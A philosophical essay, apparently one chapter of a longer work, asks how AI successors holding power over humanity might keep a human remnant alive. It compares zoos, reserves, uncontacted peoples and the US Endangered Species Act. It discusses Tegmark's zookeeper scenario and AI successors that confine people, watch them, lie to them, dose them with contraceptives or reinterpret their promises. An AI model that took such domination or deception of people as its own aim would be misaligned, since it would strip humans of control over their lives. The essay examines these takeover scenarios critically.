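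Defenders of zoos can answer that freedom comes in degrees. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, point out that zoo animals have some freedoms wild animals lack, such as freedom from hunger and disease, although they may have less choice about how to behave. A good zoo can give them more choice, for instance by letting them decide when to go outside and whom to sit with. Browning and Veit develop this defence in *What Are Zoos For?*, arguing that the best zoos of the future should exist primarily for the animals.

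The strongest consideration in favour of captivity is that species can go extinct without it. Conservationists proposed taking the last Christmas Island pipistrelles, a kind of small bat, into captivity, but the authorities agreed too late and the species died out. Someone who thinks extinction is bad in itself should find it hard to say that keeping the bats in a decent enclosure would have been worse.

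In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (2009), Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals want freedom only for what it brings them, so painless captivity does not harm them. He reaches this conclusion by contrasting them with humans, most of whom form plans for their lives and have a fundamental interest in pursuing them. AI successors who accepted his argument for keeping giraffes in zoos would therefore have to reject it for people.

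### Four ways of keeping people

Conservationists have alternatives to zoos, which differ in how much the keepers manage.

| Arrangement | Food | Breeding | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | Keepers provide it | Keepers plan it | Keepers confine and transfer animals |
| Sanctuary | Keepers provide most of it | Keepers usually prevent it | Animals roam inside a large enclosure |
| Managed reserve | Animals mostly find their own | Animals choose mates, but managers may limit numbers | Managers maintain boundaries and sometimes move animals |
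| Untrammeled wilderness | Animals find their own | Nobody manages it | Nobody manages it |

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "zookeeper" scenario in which an all-powerful AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals and sometimes lament their fate. The AI might keep a minimal breeding population as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It would supply food, safety and just enough stimulation to make the people interesting to watch. This is Jamieson's case of captivity for amusement, and curiosity is no better a reason to keep people captive than it is for pandas.

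Tegmark also suggests that the zoo could have a kinder origin, in which the AI was designed to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. It does this by confining them to a "happiness factory" with drugs and virtual reality. They are far more numerous than the people kept as museum pieces, and probably happier, but they have no more say in how they live.

In September 1906, the Bronx Zoo in New York displayed Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo, in its monkey house, sometimes in a cage with an orangutan. A sign gave his height and weight. Black ministers led by James Gordon protested, and the zoo then let Benga walk around the grounds, where crowds followed and jeered at him. By the end of the month he had left for an orphanage in Brooklyn. He later worked in Virginia. He hoped to return to Africa but never did, and he killed himself in 1916.

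The ministers complained that the zoo was exhibiting a man as if he were an ape, and more comfortable quarters would not have answered that complaint. Gruen's point about dignity explains why better than any measure of the man's diet or health could. The zoo's director, William Hornaday, shows that a keeper can be devoted to the survival of a species and still treat a person with contempt. He was one of the leading conservationists of his time, and in 1907 his zoo sent 15 bison to a reserve in Oklahoma to help restore a species that hunters had nearly wiped out.

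A sanctuary would be kinder. The Performing Animal Welfare Society runs one, ARK 2000, on 2,300 acres in California for animals from circuses, zoos and private owners. *Captive Wildlife Sanctuaries*, by someone who works with the society, describes elephants roaming its hills while bears and big cats stay mostly out of sight among the trees. The bears' and cats' enclosures have high fences. Sanctuaries exist to care for individual animals, not to preserve species, so most don't allow breeding. AI successors that followed this model could give the last generation of humans long and pleasant lives, but humanity would then die out.

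Animals in a managed reserve live mostly by their own efforts, but managers sometimes step in. In South Africa, for example, they move African wild dogs between small fenced reserves to prevent inbreeding. People in a similar reserve could farm, marry and raise children as they liked, while AI successors controlled the borders and perhaps the size of the population. They might notice their keepers only when someone wanted to leave or a village grew too large. Whether people could live well there would depend on how often and why the keepers stepped in.

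The US Wilderness Act of 1964 offers the least managed arrangement. It protects land "untrammeled by man", meaning free from human control, where "man himself is a visitor who does not remain". For a human remnant, this would mean a territory that AI successors might visit but would not manage. The arrangement would be close to the sovereignty that Donaldson and Kymlicka want for wild animals, though they would let outsiders help in emergencies.

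Strict non-intervention can end in extinction. Almost all of Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, is legally wilderness. By 2018 it had only two wolves left, and they were too closely related to have healthy young. New wolves had once crossed from the mainland on ice bridges, but warmer winters had made these less common. The National Park Service then brought in 19 wolves. This arguably broke with the idea of untrammeled land, but people had helped to cause the problem by warming the climate. Gruen thinks a wild free of human management is unrealistic, according to the introduction to Marshall's interview with her, *Philosophy of Captivity*.

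AI successors would have an easier time than the Park Service, because people can ask for help. The successors could stay out of human territory until its inhabitants invited them in.

### Whether a comfortable reserve is still captivity

Suppose AI successors set aside a territory the size of Ireland for five million people, with good farmland, modern hospitals and no poverty. Its residents might live better than most people do today. To decide whether they are captives, in Gruen's sense of people whom others confine, control and supply, it helps to ask whether five conditions hold:

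- Residents can leave.
- They decide whether, when and with whom to have children.
- They can live without the successors watching them.
- They know who set up the reserve and why.
- They govern themselves.

A border alone does not make people captives. Humans cannot yet live permanently away from Earth, but no one is holding us here. A reserve's residents would be confined if the successors stopped them at the border, or let them out only into a country where they could not survive. Ota Benga was legally free for his last ten years but could not get home. If the successors had taken all the land outside, they could still provide some way out by setting up several reserves with different rules and letting people move between them.

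Residents' control over their own reproduction is harder to reconcile with a fixed territory. If every couple had three children, five million people would become about 38 million in five generations. The successors could secretly put contraceptives in the water, which would be the Nuremberg zoo's approach with more effective drugs. Or they could tell the residents how much land there was and let them decide how to respond. Any limits the residents adopted might be harsh, but the residents could debate and change them. Leaving reproduction to the residents also rules out pressing people to have children because their genes are rare.

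Privacy matters even when the watchers mean well. Each kākāpō wears a transmitter for its own protection, and AI successors could give every resident of a human reserve a device that called a doctor at the first sign of a stroke. A patient who chooses to wear a heart monitor can take it off, but residents who could not remove their devices would have every quarrel and love affair in front of their keepers. *Reading Zoos in the Age of the Anthropocene* discusses the film scholar Anat Pick's view that privacy is about recognizing another's separate existence. That seems right about people too, because someone whom others may always watch has no part of life that is hers alone.

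Residents also need to know their situation, because otherwise their contentment proves little. Gruen notes that captives may alter their desires to suit their confinement. Successors could cause this by lying. If people believed the air outside was poisonous, nobody would try to leave, even without a fence, and a survey might find that everyone was free to go and preferred to stay.

Self-government has to cover things that matter, so residents would need control of their own farms, courts and hospitals, and a way to renegotiate the terms of the reserve. A council that chose the school holidays while the successors decided how much water the farms got would have little power. Running these institutions also takes more people than preserving genetic diversity does. About a hundred people could carry most of humanity's genetic variation for centuries, and they could elect a council, but they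 could not staff a hospital or train the next generation of surgeons.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. A monk gives up having children, much of his privacy and most decisions about his day, but he is not a captive if he knew what he was choosing and can leave. Knowing what one is choosing and being free to leave can therefore make up for losing a good deal of control. But a child born in the monastery would not have chosen that life, and neither would the second generation in a reserve, so people must still be free to leave as they grow up.

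If the successors forbade anyone to leave but met the other four conditions, the reserve would be more like a blockaded country than a zoo. Its people would have good reason to object to their confinement, but they would still raise their own children and run their own affairs. If they could neither leave nor find out the truth, the hospitals and farmland would only make their captivity more comfortable.

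## What changes when the preserved are persons

People living in a reserve, unlike condors, could tell its keepers what was wrong with it. This affects both what AI successors would owe people and how hard people would be to keep.

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams observes that oppressed people come of age when they speak for themselves instead of relying on reformers from the group that oppresses them. Other animals will never speak for themselves, so humans will always have to act as their trustees, and the only question about them is how we should treat them. But a man who thinks the only question about women is how men should treat them is already prejudiced, because women can answer him. AI successors that made a plan for humanity without consulting any humans would make the same mistake.

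People can also refuse to be preserved on someone else's terms. A woman could understand a breeding plan and want no part in it, whereas a kākāpō that struggles when a ranger picks it up has no opinion of the recovery programme. People can also make agreements. A small surviving human population would have little to offer AI successors, but people might have made a deal earlier, while AI systems still needed them, and a promise doesn't lapse because its recipient has become weak.

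People's ability to resist counts partly against them. Unlike a few hundred parrots, a few million people could sabotage a power station or build a rival AI. To prevent this, AI successors might offer people better terms, or might confine them more tightly than they would any harmless animal. But people can also conserve themselves. They grow food, set bones and raise children without outside help, whereas wild condor populations still need staff to add birds. Unless AI successors had already ruined the climate or the soil, they could preserve a human population mostly by leaving it enough land.

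### What a reason to preserve the species adds

Individual rights would forbid AI successors from massacring people but, as the example of one-child families showed, might not prevent the population from declining. A reason to preserve the species itself therefore matters most when the population shrinks without anyone being wronged.

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* proposes leaving our resources to AI systems with better lives. It starts from the widely accepted claim that we should not benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more, even if our choice changes who will exist. Shiller argues that we should then also greatly benefit future generations when doing so requires little sacrifice, even if that means making them artificial. He sees no clear line between harming the future and failing to improve it, because a choice that determines who exists does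 not make particular future people better or worse off.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he allows that people may have a right to choose natural children. Humanity could die out gradually, with each generation much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their "artificial progeny" for company. One can resist his argument by counting benefits to future generations but giving them less weight than harms. Shiller worries that this asymmetry would forbid policies with mixed effects, but it would do so only if harms counted for vastly more than benefits.

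Even someone who rejects Shiller's argument may find it hard to say whose rights the future he describes would violate. Some people would be sad to see humanity end, but nobody has a right that strangers have children. Humanity needs new people as Finneron-Burns's forest needs new trees, but no particular couple has to have them. A species-level reason, such as Frick's appeal to the final value of humanity, would still count against the decline. AI successors that accepted this reason could not force anyone to have children, but they could make raising children easier and tell people honestly how few humans were left.

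After the last human died, AI successors might raise children from embryos that people had donated for that purpose. This would not wrong the donors, but the children would grow up without any human adults, and the AI successors would need a better justification for that than a wish to keep the species going.

### Peoples who live without contact

The Indigenous peoples who avoid contact with outsiders may be the people alive today whose position is most like a human remnant's. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Survival International, which campaigns for their rights, says that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon.

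For decades, Brazil's government sought contact with isolated Indigenous peoples because it thought this would benefit them. In 1987 it became the first government to adopt a policy of no contact, and Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador later adopted similar ones. According to Brasil de Fato, Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, now seeks contact only when a group is at risk of extermination. Sydney Possuelo, the first director of Funai's unit for uncontacted peoples, told Survival International that these peoples may approach outsiders if they see fit, but that outsiders must not approach them.

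Each people therefore decides whether to make contact, but officials decide whether to recognise that it exists and where to set the boundaries of its land. Brasil 247 (2026) reports that Brazil has 114 records of isolated peoples and has confirmed 29. One of the confirmed peoples is the Kawahiva of the Rio Pardo, who may number only a few dozen. People had reported their presence since at least the 1980s, and Funai confirmed it in 1999. The justice ministry published the boundaries of their territory in 2016, but Funai began marking them on the ground only in 2026, and the president still had to ratify them.

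India keeps outsiders away from North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants shoot arrows at visitors. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who, according to Latin America Bureau's *Survival International report*, had repeatedly tried to contact them. The police arrested people who had helped him reach the island, but left the islanders alone. So India treats the arrows as a refusal of contact. Yet its government plans to build a port, an airport and a city on Great Nicobar, where most of the Shompen live without contact. In 2019 a Shompen woman said, "We don't want outsiders in our forests."

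Survival International, a campaign group, estimates that businesses extracting or exploiting resources threaten 96 per cent of uncontacted groups, and that almost half of them could disappear within ten years. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on these peoples, said he lacked the information to endorse the ten-year claim but thought the world was at a tipping point.

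Independent evidence suggests that legal protection is incomplete. The Yavarí-Tapiche corridor, on the border between Brazil and Peru, is about the size of Tunisia and has the world's highest concentration of isolated peoples. Centro de Trabalho Indigenista (2025), a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous peoples, found that 83 per cent of the corridor has some form of protection. But research described in Centro de Trabalho Indigenista (2026) found oil and gas projects, logging concessions, mines and new roads overlapping it. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* reports critics' view that governments neglect these peoples partly because they don't vote.

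Some anthropologists object to the no-contact policy itself. In 2015 Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* that small isolated populations are unlikely to survive in the long run, and that governments should plan careful contact, with medical care ready, before loggers or miners arrive. Survival International holds that the peoples' refusal of contact settles the matter, though a people that has never heard of vaccines cannot take them into account when it decides to stay away.

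AI successors would not carry influenza, so the medical reason for avoiding contact would not apply to them, but they would still have reason to stay away from people who had refused contact. The successors might object that these people did not understand the medicine or safety they were turning down. But unlike the Brazilian government, they could explain the offer in a language people knew and accept a second refusal.

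### Rights that a people can waive

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, sets out rights that indigenous peoples hold collectively, including the rights to govern themselves, to live as distinct peoples and to stay on their land unless they consent to leave. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the declaration but later endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but courts and UN bodies use it to interpret binding treaties.

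In 2016, the Organization of American States declared that peoples in isolation have a right to remain so. According to Survival International, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights later held that Ecuador had violated the rights of two such peoples, the Tagaeri and Taromenane, by allowing oil extraction and illegal logging on their land.

Collective rights could protect a human remnant as a community, as well as its individual members. They still differ from a species-level reason for preservation because a people, unlike the kākāpō, can waive its rights. If its members decide to move to the city and merge with their neighbours, nobody has violated their rights.

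The decline of small languages shows why this matters. By common estimates, about two-fifths of the world's languages are endangered. In 1992 the linguist Peter Ladefoged described a speaker of Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers in Kenya, whose teenage sons spoke only Swahili. The man smiled when he told Ladefoged this, because he was proud that his sons had been to school. Ladefoged questioned whether he himself had any standing to say the man was wrong.

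It is hard to answer that the father wronged the Dahalo language. A better reply is that many families give up a language under pressure. Schools in New Zealand once punished children for speaking Māori, and by the 1970s few young children spoke it. In 1982 Māori communities began opening preschools called kōhanga reo, or "language nests", where older speakers talked to small children only in Māori. The government made Māori an official language in 1987. In the 2023 census about 214,000 people said they could hold an everyday conversation in it, up from about 186,000 five years earlier.

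A language can keep declining despite public support. Children in Wales have to study Welsh at school, but the number of people who said they could speak it fell from about 562,000 in 2011 to 538,000 in 2021. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of the Alaskan language Eyak, died in 2008, but a few enthusiasts have learnt some Eyak from a dictionary and recordings that remained.

Programmes to preserve endangered languages are the closest human precedent for preserving a population that is shrinking without being forced to. Outsiders can pay for teachers and keep recordings, but a language stays alive only if its speakers choose to use it with their children. If AI successors respected people's right to decide whether to have children, humanity's survival would likewise depend on people choosing to have them.

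### People evicted for parks

Governments have also removed people to protect animals. When Uganda made Bwindi forest a national park in 1991, largely to protect mountain gorillas, it evicted the Batwa people, who had lived there by hunting and gathering. The park had about 300 gorillas in the 1990s and more than 400 in a 2018 survey. By then, many Batwa were landless and poor. Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled in their favour in 2021, and the government appealed.

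The Central Kalahari Game Reserve in Botswana is a more troubling precedent, because the British administration created it in 1961 partly so that the San who lived there could continue hunting and gathering. In 1997 and 2002 Botswana's government moved most of them out. It argued that they now kept livestock and hunted with guns and horses, and that this was incompatible with protecting wildlife. In 2006 the High Court ruled for the San, but the government then let only those named in the case return freely.

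The San lost their homes partly because they had changed how they lived. AI successors that kept a human population because they admired its old customs might likewise object when its members wanted new ones. People's right to live on their own land does not depend on living as their grandparents did, so it protects them better than a keeper's admiration for their way of life.

### Protectors of the same species

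These cases are closer than the kākāpō's to the position of a human remnant, because the people in them can claim rights and complain when others violate them. Those rights would also protect eight billion people as firmly as eight hundred, and cover how people live as well as whether they survive.

Those who protect uncontacted peoples belong to the same species as the people they protect. Davi Kopenawa, a Yanomami leader in Brazil, writes of uncontacted peoples he has never met that "they have the same blood as us". An official who keeps loggers out of a territory can picture his own children dying of influenza. People who leave a reserve can marry outsiders and join the larger society. Above all, the weaker group has allies among the stronger, including judges, journalists and voters. Human motives and institutions helped secure these protections, so the protections are weak evidence that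 AI successors would protect people too.

Whether AI successors ought to respect the same rights depends on what the rights are based on. If a woman has them because she can plan her life and object to what others do to her, any moral agent should respect them. But if she has them because she is our fellow human, that reason doesn't extend to AI successors, which aren't human.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

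In a talk reported in The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), Williams defended a preference for humans that has this second basis. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which humans could matter, but that they matter to us. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent they are.

Singer calls this kind of preference speciesism, by analogy with racism. He thinks we should look instead at each individual's characteristics, such as self-awareness. Williams asks why those characteristics should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, because we also value that. If they count because a world containing them is better, he thinks that claim brings back the point of view of the universe. He also sees a difference from racism. When racists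 had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support.

Williams then imagines the arrival of benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people collaborate and others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters are appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we give people special consideration for being human.

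Williams makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens come to think things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. Someone who trusts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and she could not be sure that any hesitation she felt wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. At that point, Williams says, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

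Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could conclude that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. If that really were the case, he says, we should reject our tribal instinct.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu replies that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on things like chromosomes and who can breed with whom. He thinks we would hardly care if we discovered that half the people we know were made of silicon. Grau, who sides with Williams, answers that the idea of humanity in ordinary moral thought is older and broader than the biological one, so we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human. This defence may help AI more than Grau intends, because if silicon neighbours can be human in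 this sense, perhaps AI systems that had grown up among people could be too, though few AI systems would have lived as our neighbours do.

Savulescu says self-interest could justify fighting back against aliens who tried to kill us to make the world better. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right.

People can be morally right to resist the aliens even if they feel no loyalty to their species. On Regan's view, the aliens may not kill people or alter their minds against their will, however much good would come of it, and the same rule would protect aliens from us. Williams's story is therefore a greater problem for utilitarians such as Singer than for people who believe in individual rights. But if the aliens harmed nobody and used honest argument to persuade most people to follow Shiller's advice and have few children, the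 resisters could not object on the basis of rights. They could still appeal to loyalty, which might give them a good reason to have children and urge others to do the same.

### A loyalty AI successors need not share

Loyalty would not give the aliens that reason. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) explain that a reason of partiality comes from an attachment someone values for its own sake, so a person without the attachment has no such reason. If your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers on the other, you may be allowed to save him first, but a passer-by who has never met any of them doesn't have that justification.

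AI successors would be in the passer-by's position, or in a worse one for us if they were loyal to their own kind. Someone who defends our preference for humans on the grounds that humans are our own kind could not easily call that loyalty irrational.

Williams also thought that a person's reasons depend on the motives she already has. Grau stresses that these motives include loyalties and emotional habits as well as desires, and that imagination can change them. An AI successor indifferent to people might therefore have a reason to care about them if reflection on its other commitments could lead it to do so.

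AI successors might form their own attachment to humanity because humans built them. Cohen gave two reasons for keeping human beings as they are, that they have a certain kind of value and "that they are us". AI successors could not give the second reason, but Cohen also thought people may cherish a thing for its connection with them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with a worn-out dining table that a family keeps because a much-loved relative built it. But the family's reason depends on their love for the relative, and a shared history can also leave one party with bad memories of the other.

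Even if AI successors felt no attachment to humanity, people's loyalty to it would give them an indirect reason to let it continue. A passer-by on a pier has no special reason to save your drowning brother, but he has good reason not to hold you back when you try. Similarly, AI successors could recognise that many people wanted humanity to continue, and leave them the land and the freedom to raise children. They would have this reason only while there were people who wanted humanity to continue.

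## How protections fare when they become costly

AI successors might give up almost nothing at first by leaving people enough land to raise children, but a great deal once they found other uses for the land. Humans have often promised to protect a species or a place when they expected to give up little, and learnt later how much they would have to give up. The best-known example is the snail darter, a fish three inches long.

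### The snail darter

The US Congress passed the Endangered Species Act almost unanimously in 1973. The Act forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harming, hunting or trapping it. It also requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they authorise, fund or carry out is likely to jeopardise a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. A 1966 law had directed agencies to protect habitat only where this was practicable and consistent with their main work, but Congress dropped that condition in 1973.

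Four months before the Act passed, the biologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a kind of perch, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, had been building the Tellico Dam on that river since 1967. The dam's reservoir would flood the fish's only known habitat, as well as farmland and the site of Echota, once the Cherokees' sacred capital. After the government listed the fish as endangered, biologists and local residents sued to stop the dam.

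In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against completing a dam that threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Chief Justice Warren Burger admitted that some might find it curious to halt a nearly finished dam, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, for one of about 130 known species of darter. But he concluded that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". He refused to weigh the dam against the fish because Congress had treated the value of endangered species as "incalculable".

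That word came from a House committee report, which applied it to the genetic heritage that species carry. The committee argued mainly from self-interest, since an unstudied plant might contain a cure for cancer. So even this strong protection rested partly on instrumental value. AI successors that had already sequenced every human genome would have little such reason to protect people.

Congress amended the Act less than five months after the ruling, according to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026). It created a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, that could exempt a project even if it would drive a species extinct. The committee first had to find that the project had no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweighed those of other courses of action, and that it was in the public interest.

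In January 1979 the committee voted unanimously to refuse Tellico an exemption, even though most of the money for the dam had already been committed. GAO's *The Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam Project* (1977), a government audit, put the amount committed at about $103 million and the cost of finishing at no more than $19 million. The Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979) explains that the TVA could instead remove part of the dam and develop the valley around a free-flowing river. The committee's staff found that the two plans had comparable costs and benefits, so the dam was not clearly better. On the same day the committee exempted the Grayrocks dam in Wyoming, on condition that its builders release enough water for whooping cranes downstream and pay $7.5 million into a fund for the cranes' habitat.

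Tellico's supporters in Congress then bypassed the committee. According to LCV's *Endangered Species* (1979), a campaign group's record of votes, they slipped an exemption for the dam into a House spending bill without discussion. The Senate voted 53–45 to remove it, but accepted it 48–44 when the question came back. LCV notes that the exemption freed the dam from the Endangered Species Act and every other federal law. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill, and the TVA closed the gates in November 1979. The fish's defenders had won in the Supreme Court, in the committee and in the first Senate vote, but losing the second Senate vote was enough to end the fish's protection from the dam.

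The snail darter survived anyway. The TVA had moved some of the fish to the nearby Hiwassee River, where they lasted, although the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1979) had doubted that they would. Biologists later found populations elsewhere. In 2022 the Service declared the species recovered and took it off the endangered list.

Three years later, Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues compared the fish's DNA and anatomy with those of its relatives and concluded in *Current Biology* that it had never been a separate species. They classed it as an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which also lives west of the Mississippi. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who had argued the fish's case before the Supreme Court, objected that the researchers belonged to a school of biologists who combine species that others would keep separate. If the researchers are right, the dam never threatened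 a whole species, though it would still have destroyed the only population then known in Tennessee.

The dispute shows a weakness in any protection that depends on classification. AI successors that had promised to keep humanity alive could adopt Bostrom's definition of humanity, which includes them, and then treat the end of *Homo sapiens* as the loss of a local population. A promise to the people living in a particular place would be harder to reinterpret.

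### The Act in 2025 and 2026

For decades, the US government's definition of "harm" under the Endangered Species Act included changes to habitat that actually killed or injured animals, for example by preventing them from feeding or breeding. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995. In April 2025 the government proposed withdrawing it. After receiving about 358,000 public comments, it did so in a rule that took effect on 14 September 2026. In the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of "Harm" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the agencies adopt Justice Antonin Scalia's argument, from his dissent in the 1995 case, that a ban on taking animals covers only acts aimed at particular animals. They say the old definition had turned a ban on killing and capturing animals into a system for controlling private land. The Department of the Interior (2026) adds that the change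 will reduce burdens on landowners.

According to Mondaq's *Rescission Of The "Harm" Rule* (2026), an agency memo goes further, concluding that changing habitat that no animal currently occupies is never a "take", whatever happens to the species afterwards. In *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, an article for a campaign group that opposes the rule, Bittel (2026) compares spearing the last fish in a pond with filling in the pond, since both eliminate the species. Federal agencies must still avoid destroying critical habitat. Opponents have filed seven lawsuits, one on behalf of 21 states.

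This distinction could matter more to people than to fish. If AI successors kept a rule against killing people but read it as Scalia read the Act, they could drain a region's rivers to cool their computers without breaking the rule. Many species decline because they lose habitat. KMUW's *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump’s Endangered Species Act changes* (2026) reports that Attwater's prairie chicken, a bird of the Texas and Louisiana coast, numbered about a million in the 1900s. About 200 are left, on less than 1 per cent of their original prairie.

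The exemption committee met on 31 March 2026 for the first time since 1992, when it exempted some logging in northern spotted owl habitat (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). This time it exempted all oil and gas activity on federal waters in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026) call this the broadest exemption in the Act's history. Rice's whale lives in the Gulf, and the government last estimated that about 51 remained.

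The United States was at war with Iran, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that environmental lawsuits threatened the supply of oil. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that companies had been drilling while following measures to protect the whales and other species. The committee had compared the dam with its alternatives in 1979, but in 2026 several members said they had no discretion, because the Act requires an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security.

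By December 2026, opponents had made little progress in court. According to the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), a judge dismissed three environmental lawsuits because only an appeals court may review the committee's decisions. Environmental groups had also withdrawn their petitions in the appeals court. The case still before that court, brought by the oil and gas industry, concerns whether the committee may require protective measures in return for an exemption.

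The dunes sagebrush lizard lives only in the Permian Basin, the country's largest oil-producing region, according to SEJ's *Judge Strips Protections for Imperiled Lizard at Trump DOI's Request* (2026). The government listed it as endangered in 2024, and Texas sued. Two years later, a new administration agreed to drop the listing instead of defending it, and a judge approved the settlement.

The Act has still done a good deal. By Bittel's count, only 32 of roughly 1,700 listed species have gone extinct, though a species can stay on the list for decades without recovering. Courts still enforce the Act. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act Updates* (2026) reports that on 30 March 2026, the day before the committee met, a federal court struck down four rules that had weakened the reviews agencies must carry out. In November a court in Hawaii rejected the review for a sale of seabed mining leases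 off American Samoa. According to Nossaman's *Court Rejects Narrow "Agency Action" Definition Under The ESA* (2026), officials had considered only the first surveys and not the mining that might follow. The same court rejected a second sale's review two weeks later. The lease rulings require fuller reviews but do not forbid mining, and they came before anyone had built anything, when stopping cost far less than it did at Tellico.

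### Parks and wolves

Governments weaken protections for land in much the same way. Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues counted such decisions in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019). Between 1892 and 2018, 73 countries made 3,749 legal changes that relaxed the rules in a protected area, shrank it or abolished it. These changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain, and relaxed the rules in another 1.66 million square kilometres. About 62 per cent were connected with industrial-scale development such as mining, oil extraction and large farms.

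About 78 per cent of the changes had happened since 2000, though by then there were many more parks to weaken and records were better. Golden Kroner and colleagues also found that in the first ten months of 2020, as the pandemic damaged their economies, at least 22 countries weakened park rules, cut park budgets, or proposed doing so. Another 17 maintained or increased their support.

Protected areas covered about 20 million square kilometres of land in 2018, and governments had fully withdrawn protection from an area equal to only about 2.5 per cent of that. The true share is probably higher, because many countries' records are incomplete. Most parks have kept their legal status so far, but many of them are on high, dry or remote land that few people wanted, so their survival is weaker evidence of what happens when protection is expensive.

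Europe's wolves became costly because protecting them worked. Their numbers in the European Union grew from about 11,000 in 2012 to more than 20,000 in 2023. The European Commission estimated that they were killing at least 65,500 farm animals a year. This included only about one in every 1,500 sheep, but a single shepherd could lose thirty in a night. In 2022 the countries that belong to the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, rejected a Swiss proposal to lower the wolf's protected status. Two years later they accepted a similar proposal from the EU, and in 2025 the EU lowered the wolf from strict to ordinary protection in its own law. Governments may now allow more hunting, as long as wolf populations remain healthy.

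Supporters of the change could reasonably say that a recovered species doesn't need emergency rules. Many conservation scientists replied that several wolf populations had not yet recovered, and that fences and guard dogs prevent attacks better than hunting does. Whichever side is right, the wolf's case shows that a protection that exists only to prevent extinction can be weakened once a species is judged to be out of danger. A human population that grew from ten thousand to ten million might lose its protection for the same reason, just as its farms began to get in the way.

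### What made some protections last

New York's state forests have been safer than most. The state began protecting them in 1885, and in 1894 voters amended the state constitution to require that they be kept "forever" as wild forest. Any change must be approved by two successively elected legislatures and then by voters, so no one could quietly add an exemption to a spending bill, as Tellico's supporters did. Voters have allowed some exceptions, such as a highway and ski trails, but the protected area has grown from about 700,000 acres to nearly three million.

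Difficult procedures and economic usefulness both helped protect New York's forests. New Yorkers wanted the forests partly to keep water flowing into the Erie Canal and the Hudson River, so powerful businesses had an interest in protecting them. People living under AI successors would by definition have no such use to those successors. They would have to rely more heavily on procedures, which work only if the agents who could break them mostly choose not to.

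Outside enforcement also matters. Citizens can sue under the Endangered Species Act, and without their lawsuits the TVA would have finished its dam. The protection was weak in 2026 because an exemption depended on one official's finding about national security. AI successors could reduce that danger by requiring several independent systems to approve any exemption and by making each exemption expire after a few years.

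Under the Grayrocks settlement, the builders got their dam and the cranes got water and money for their habitat, so neither the builders nor the cranes' defenders had much reason to keep fighting. AI successors might likewise find it easier to keep their promises to people if they could build a power station in one valley by paying to restore another. Unlike the cranes, though, the people living where the station would be built would have to agree.

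The snail darter survived because some of the fish were living in another river when the dam closed. Separate human territories under different AI systems would give humanity the same kind of protection against extinction, though moving a few hundred people to a second territory would not help those left in the first.

### Weitzman's ark

The economist Martin Weitzman thought conservationists should admit that they cannot save everything and choose more carefully. In *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), he imagined that Noah has limited room on his ark and must decide which species to take. Weitzman proposed ranking each species by

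R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctness, which conservationists often measure from a family tree. U is its usefulness or the pleasure people get from its existence, ΔP is the increase in its chance of survival if it is protected, and C is the cost of protecting it. Noah boards the species with the highest score first and works down until the ark is full. Under Weitzman's simplifying assumptions, almost every species should get either full protection or none.

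The rule can justify some uncomfortable choices, such as ranking a very distinct species low because it will probably survive without help or because nothing is likely to save it. Critics point out that Weitzman treated each species' chance of survival as independent of the others. A bee that pollinates a rare orchid, for example, should get some credit for helping the orchid survive.

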